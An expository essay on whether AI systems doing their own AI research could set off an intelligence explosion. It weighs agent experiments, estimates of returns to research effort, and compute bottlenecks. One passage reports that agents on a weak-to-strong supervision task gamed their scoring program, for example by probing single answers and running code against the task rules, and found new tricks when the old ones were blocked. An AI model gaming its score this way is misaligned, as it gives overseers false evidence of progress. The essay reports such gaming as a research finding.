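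This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final scores, regardless of chip time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. Models are reaching a good answer much sooner, while the best answer they eventually reach is improving more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model rate the originality of 540 solutions from 18 AI models. It labeled each solution as tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, changing a known part or inventing a new one. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their solutions combined known parts, and only 8% changed one. A task with a fixed score and 40 hours of chip time probably rewards skillful recombination more than invention, for both people and AI models.

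People were still better at telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its scores varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

Anthropic tried a more ambitious experiment earlier in the year. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and makes mistakes. The goal is to train the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

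The score is the share of the gap that a method closes. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that scores 0.23 would bring the strong model to about 65%, and one that scores 0.97 would bring it to over 79%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or about 800 hours of combined work, for around $18,000. Some agents succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

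The comparison favored the agents, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could try anything and worked for many more hours. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect repeated guessing. Still, the agents did so much better than 0.23 that the result is evidence that AI can make progress on an open research problem.

The agents did need help choosing research directions. In the successful run, people gave each agent a different, loosely described direction. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few popular approaches and scored lower. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, concluded that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left for people in this work. Wen and colleagues are less sure that the role takes much taste, and suggest that a good spread of ideas may be enough, in which case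 a company could simply instruct its agents to pursue different ideas.

A follow-up applied the method to ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, guided by public tests of the behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best methods greatly reduced the bad behavior while mostly preserving the models' general abilities. For deception, the agents' best method also beat ideas from experienced researchers.

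### When AI chooses the question

AI systems have also attempted the entire research process, including choosing the question. The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Chan and colleagues count this as an early proof of concept.

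One success out of three at a workshop doesn't prove much, partly because peer review is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two newer AI models reviewed five papers whose questions an AI had chosen. One model judged all five good enough for a workshop, while the other was stricter and twice recommended rejection. Both gave high marks for correctness and low marks for novelty and generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could partly predict the paper's main answer from the study's design. This suggests that an AI left to itself may choose safe questions, though AI reviewers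 may not be the best judges of what is interesting.

An AGI may also have trouble choosing among its own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank follow-up experiments. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. AI auditors reviewed the results and considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They judged that 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

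The models proposed plenty of worthwhile experiments, but their rankings were less useful. The top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite more often than a random choice would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. This matters to a company that can't afford to run every experiment, while a company with enough chips could run them all and ignore the ranking.

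### New ideas in mathematics

Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science have now shown that AI can produce new ideas, including ones that experts had missed or thought impossible. These results refute skeptics' long-standing claim that language models only rearrange what people have already written.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Better methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis the time they need in the worst case must still grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some positive constant c, so adding some fixed number of switches would always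 double the work. The new algorithm beats this limit because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n.

Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis was true, so the AI wasn't repeating a view it had learned from experts. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers had found simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm for it without human input.

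The Fourier transform is a more practical example. It breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its component frequencies, and since the 1960s the standard fast method has taken about n log n steps for a signal of n numbers. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October and that need very slightly fewer steps. In November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough in the standard mathematical model, and that no method in that model can do better.

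For a signal of a billion numbers, log n is about 30 (in base 2) and its square root is about 5.5, so the new method would need roughly a fifth or a sixth as many steps if each formula gave the exact count. But such formulas leave out constant factors, which can be so large that the older method remains faster on any real computer. The proof establishes that the idea is new and correct. Engineers would still have to time the method to find out whether it makes anything run faster.

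### When no proof can check the idea

Most ideas in AI research are of this second kind. Researchers can hardly prove that a network will be better overall if it does less calculation on easy words, so somebody has to train one and test it. The questions are also less well defined than in mathematics. Mathematicians had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely and agreed that it mattered long before any AI worked on it. An AI researcher may have to decide what "better" means before starting.

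A score can be used in place of a proof, but AI agents are good at finding ways to raise a score without solving the problem. The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision sent their answers to a program that returned only an overall score. They discovered that they could learn the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score went up. On programming problems, they were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgments, but they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

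Even a genuine improvement may not carry over to other models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they adapted the idea badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents worked with.

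Hiding the score also makes the problems harder. For four of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the best human attempts to 0.54 times. This comparison is unfair to the model because the human experts could see the score, and four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Without the score, the model built its own tests, often from public datasets that it guessed would resemble the hidden ones.

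AI might eventually take over the judging as well. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations identified many of the same faults as the human graders, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed to judge just as well.

If AI had become good at discovery in general, public records should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026) looked for such signs and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws. OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, reported 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though by less, and this was before the results of October and November.

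They found no clear acceleration in efforts to make programs more efficient, the kind of work closest to designing a faster thinker. One of their examples is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but only five contributions credit AI, and those account for a fairly small share of the gain. The best methods for solving several other well-known problems also improved at their usual pace or more slowly.

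The difficulty of checking ideas can't be the whole explanation, because timing an entry in the nanoGPT contest is almost as reliable as checking a proof by computer. METR suggests several other possibilities, including that people have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws. AI companies may also be keeping their best efficiency gains secret. Anthropic deliberately limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 can help with developing leading AI models, so outsiders can't readily use it for this kind of work.

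The speed of a new thinking system is easy to measure, but tests of its accuracy only cover the abilities someone thought to test. An AGI that cut computation as far as it could without lowering the test scores could produce a fast system that had lost an important ability the tests didn't cover. Wen and colleagues expect writing good tests to become the main bottleneck in safety research, and the same could happen in the design of faster thinking systems.

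### Comparing the tests

Results can become outdated within months, so the table lists the main experiments by the age of the model they tested.

| Test | Model | Who supplied the question | Who or what judged the answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | People, with suggested directions | An automatic score | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
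| Reducing bad behavior (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | People | Public tests | Large reductions in ten kinds of bad behavior |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | People | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |
| Research debugging (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | People | Bugs that researchers had already fixed | 32 of 41 |
| Designing experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Claude Opus 5.5 | People | An automatic score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts |

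The models' ages can't explain the main disagreement. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8, yet it did extremely well on weak-to-strong supervision. And Opus 4.8 succeeded at reducing bad behavior in the same summer that it failed the shadow evaluations. On TasteVal, where it had a score to follow, it designed experiments 0.84 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, which is close to expert level. The same model wrote a paper rated 1 out of 6 when it had no score to follow.

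The age of the two rejections limits what we can conclude from them about AI at the end of 2026. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, but nobody has published shadow evaluations of it. It might do much better, or it might reach its first dead end sooner and write the same kind of paper about it.

None of this evidence points to a part of research that AI can't do. Current systems can carry out experiments and have original ideas, and when their results can be scored reliably, they can design experiments as well as experts. They are weaker at choosing the question and at judging whether an answer is good enough. These skills are hard to train because training works best when a program can reliably score attempts, and people disagree about what counts as a good question or a good enough answer.

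OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But a long project isn't always open-ended. An AI could learn to work for months toward a goal set by people before it learns to set good goals itself. That might be enough for an AGI whose employer has asked it to design a faster thinking system.

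## Whether each improvement is harder to find than the last

An AGI that has designed one faster thinking system has used up one good idea. Its successor will think faster while looking for the next idea, but that idea may take more work to find.

### Why research gets harder

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and they can find each idea only once, so the next improvement of the same size has to come from something less obvious. Tadepalli gives two examples of these one-time gains in language models. Developers improved their models by removing repeated text from the web pages they trained on, and later by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

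Adding researchers also helps less than it might, because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, as copies of a single AGI probably would. One AGI that thinks twice as fast has an advantage here over two AGIs, because it knows what it has already tried.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern across industries, products and firms, and found it almost everywhere. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. By the end of their data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry was falling by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

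Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, argues that this is unsurprising because chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s and were more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling added about as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is odd to expect it to take the same number of people. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether we count doublings or equal increases in density. For AI that does its own research, counting doublings makes sense because a system that needs half as much computation can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

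### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence of this kind to argue against the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would require intelligence to grow very fast and keep growing through many rounds of improvement.

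Thorstad thinks the experience of other fields counts against the hypothesis of accelerating self-improvement. Chips needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his article adds drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have fallen rapidly. If AI research is similar, each round of self-improvement will be harder than the last and growth will slow. He also holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. According to the *Summary*, he concludes that we should consider the hypothesis unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges.

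Most replies accept that ideas get harder to find but deny that progress must therefore slow, because research effort may grow fast enough to compensate. In the past, effort grew only as fast as companies and governments could train and pay more people. If AI does the research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research effort. In standard models of economic growth, ideas get harder to find, yet growth accelerates if machines can replace workers and the economy can keep producing more machines.

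Chips show why the step can fail. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor density doubled about 25 times over roughly the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about six doublings of density. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give similar figures for the price of computing. The price halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative hardware research, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though they warn both figures may be too high.

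Chipmaking, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, is therefore also a field in which progress far outpaced the growth in research effort. People designed the chips, and doubling a chip's density doesn't double the number of designers, so progress didn't run away.

Thorstad could still be right. AI software research might be more like drug research than chip research, and even rapid progress would have to last a long time to make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His demand for evidence is reasonable, and that evidence has to include an estimate of how quickly AI research gets harder.

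### Research effort against difficulty

Eth and Davidson use an example to explain how growing research effort competes with rising difficulty. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AGIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two AGIs need three months for the six papers, and the four AGIs that follow need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of AGIs doubles each time.

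Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers instead of six, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. Research still gets harder, but the two AGIs finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. All the doublings together would fit into eight months. Doublings get faster as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of AGIs doubles each time.

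Economists usually describe this contest with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the current level of the software, E is the research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software is improving. As in Tadepalli's model, λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

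Once AI does all the research, effort grows along with the software. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up over time if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

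### Three values of r

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1. When AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table also includes a human team of fixed size for comparison.

| | Fixed human team | AI, r = 0.5 | AI, r = 1 | AI, r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
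| Second doubling | 24 months | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 96 months | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Gain in efficiency after three years | 4-fold | 5-fold | 8-fold | 68-fold |

At r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, so progress slows. It still stays ahead of the human team, whose doublings take twice as long each time, because every improvement adds some AI research effort. At r = 1, research effort grows as fast as the difficulty, so progress is steady. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months.

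The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. An r of 1.5 can also come from a λ of 1 and a β of two-thirds. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 58 months instead of 41.

Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software becomes about 30 times as efficient in about ten months. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months when people do the research, so the same gain would take people about two and a half years. Many people would call the automated progress a small intelligence explosion, although it is already slowing down. With an r of 3 and the same first doubling, the second would take 19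 days, the third 12 and the fourth under 8.

### Limits that the model leaves out

The model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden large increase in researchers produces implausibly fast progress, and the infinity at 41 months is not a forecast. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. Current models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI used no more than that, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

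Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers suddenly had 20 million. With a λ of 1, research would go 10,000 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take four and a half months would take about 20 minutes. No training run could finish in that time. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of a leading AI researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists designed the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on anything like an intelligence explosion.

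Eth and Davidson make a much more modest guess about the start of full automation. They think software might go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two.

The model also treats r as fixed, which it can't be forever. Any given set of chips has some best possible software, and r must fall to zero as AI gets close to it. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first AI able to automate its own research will be near this limit, partly because, like Chalmers, they don't think human intelligence is close to the maximum. Training such an AI will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but we can't tell from them how much there is.

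Particular techniques can stop producing gains much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity, which no AI could make more than twice as fast by improving the code. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. An AGI asked to design a faster thinking system might start with its own inference code and make several quick gains, then slow down once only deeper changes to the network remained.

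Current systems show some evidence of this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI agent that tried to speed up the training of the small language model in the nanoGPT contest. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress had nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fall much more slowly. The result comes from a single run of one agent, so a newer model might keep improving for longer. Still, extra AI effort may run into diminishing returns sooner than extra human effort on the same problem.

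### Estimates of r

People have been improving AI software for decades, so researchers can estimate r without waiting for AI to take over the work. The simplest method, which Tadepalli used, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works if both rates are steady. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, mostly from Epoch AI, and made their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of published papers.

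| Kind of software | Source | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning games by trial and error | Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | Not given |
| Computer chess | Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | Not given |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | Not given |
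| Linear programming, a method of planning | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | Not given |
| Algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | 4 | Not given |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for their three areas are all above 1, between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the areas the 90% range includes values well below 1. The widest range, from 0.4 to 2.7, is for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error.

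Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates for omissions. Most of the estimates count only improvements in the main training of a model. Developers also improve models after training and find ways to make them run faster, which might double r. New abilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, and with a fixed stock of chips the best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments rest largely on judgment, and each is big enough to move r across 1. Tadepalli's more recent estimate for efficiency alone, 1.07, is also very close to 1.

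Chan and colleagues worked out how quickly AI progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

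Progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings. Starting from full automation, all nine take about 17 months, and the ninth takes only about two weeks. AI would then make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows research down.

The calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, since a company that could run millions of AI researchers might begin much faster. But it is hard to trust in other respects. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is surprising if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r were the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The tenfold speed-up also comes less than two months before the model's speed becomes infinite, and by then the model probably no longer describes research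 well.

### Why the data are weak

The number of papers is a poor measure of the effort that goes into AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that it misses ideas from neighboring fields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past parts of a network, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would leave out that work, but adding all papers on computer vision would include many that have nothing to do with language models. Companies also do a lot of research they never publish.

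Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. This is slightly faster than efficiency grew and puts r at about 0.95, compared with their estimate of 1.9 for language models from papers. But OpenAI's figures leave out academic research, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

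The output is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

It is also unclear which kind of efficiency to count. Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, but inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns for both. The model fits an AGI that designs faster thinkers well, because a successor that needs half as much computation for the same thoughts clearly doubles the research workforce. But this is a gain in inference efficiency, while the estimates of r come mostly from training efficiency.

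Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. On a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales, so ideas could get harder to find much faster than they did in the past. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If the chips stopped coming, researchers might look for and find different ideas. Fixed computing power also limits experiments. In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill cut every estimate of r by two-thirds for this reason, which brings them all below 1.

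Some errors may instead make estimates of r too low, as Chan and colleagues point out. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, an AI that becomes more capable adds more to research than a count of researchers would imply.

### Before AI does all the research

Every use of r so far has assumed that AI supplies all the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution is already large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, with no new researchers or chips. In their calibration, this happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

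returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. From past models, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, research effort has to double to produce the next doubling in efficiency, so a gain of 4.5 points would have to double the amount of research. That is about 15% more research for each point.

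For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

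The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all improvements combined. The table keeps their other numbers the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
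| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a return of 9% a point would already be enough. But if the true gain in productivity is well below fourfold, the return might fall below even the 7% threshold. Under this calibration, it is more likely than not that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but the data are too poor to settle the matter.

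This result is compatible with an r above 1. Under full automation, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the research effort, and progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. At present, people still do part of the work, and some of AI's improvement doesn't help with research. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency adds only about 48% to the research effort, so r would have to be above about 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating.

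The gap is probably shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the 9% average probably understates the effect of the latest models. Chan and colleagues also expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold. An AGI that could do all the research would close the gap, because every doubling in its efficiency would double the research effort. Progress would then keep accelerating with an r of 1.1 but fade with an r of 0.9.

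## What research needs besides thinking

An r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion if research also needs something that better software can't supply. For example, an AGI that thinks faster still has to wait just as long for its chips to test each idea.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 70 days of thinking and writing code and 30 days of waiting for experiments. A successor that thinks 100 times faster does its part in 17 hours, but the project still takes 30.7 days. It is only about 3.3 times faster, and an infinitely fast thinker would do hardly any better. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

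total speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that gets faster, in this case 0.7, and s is how many times faster it gets.

The usual reply is that a better thinker needs less experimenting. It can run smaller tests, stop hopeless ones early, or design one experiment that settles what would otherwise have taken three. In the last column of the table, experiments take 10 days instead of 30.

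| Speed of thinking | Project with 30 days of experiments | Project with 10 days of experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 100 days | 80 days |
| 10 times faster | 37 days (2.7 times faster) | 17 days (5.9 times faster) |
| 100 times faster | 30.7 days (3.3 times faster) | 10.7 days (9.3 times faster) |
| Infinitely fast | 30 days (3.3 times faster) | 10 days (10 times faster) |

Cutting the experiments helps the fast thinker far more than it helps a person, and it may be practical only for a fast thinker. If the better experiments took ten times as much thought to plan, a person would spend 700 days thinking to save 20 days of experiments. The successor would spend seven days thinking and finish the project in 17.

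The 30% is made up, and the law assumes that the AGI does nothing useful while it waits. It could work on other projects, but their experiments would need the same chips. So if the hardware is fixed, the question is mainly how far extra thought can compensate for a shortage of computing power.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, as with gas and electric ovens in a bakery. Bakers and ovens are complements, because once every oven is full, another baker adds very little. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Tadepalli applied it to different research tasks, and it applies equally well to thinking and computing power.

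Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a standard formula for this:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking, and both equal 1 today. The table keeps K at 1 and increases only L.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 100 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
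| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the same formula with a σ of 0.5 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 in place of the two halves. Critics of the explosion argument have pointed to an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If σ were similar for AI research, AI progress without more chips could reach at most about six times its current speed, no matter how many AGIs worked on it or how fast they thought.

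Forethought doubts that the figure applies to an intelligence explosion. The studies behind such estimates typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In addition, AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Forethought considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible and puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value of σ matters little until the amount of thinking has grown by several factors of ten, so a shortage of chips would slow the later stages of an explosion but not prevent it from starting.

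That range is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought still gives only a 10–40% chance that AI could become 100,000 times as efficient to train within a year on fixed hardware.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that responds to such a change by buying a lot more computing per employee is treating the two as substitutes. In the simpler of their two models, σ is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

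This model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. But it treats a unit of computing as equally useful in every year, although AI models have become far larger. A company with 300 units of research compute can run three full-size experiments if its largest model takes 100 units to train. If the next model takes 600, the same 300 units are enough for only half an experiment.

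Their second model therefore counts experiments at the scale of the company's largest models. Measured this way, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies shifted their spending toward experiments. Companies do that when they can't manage without something. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

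If σ is 2.58, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on r. If σ is near zero, the number of experiments limits useful research effort, so more or faster AI researchers soon add nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of people could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

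The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, some of the wages come from job postings, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. The worst problem is the estimate of research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's evidence that AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

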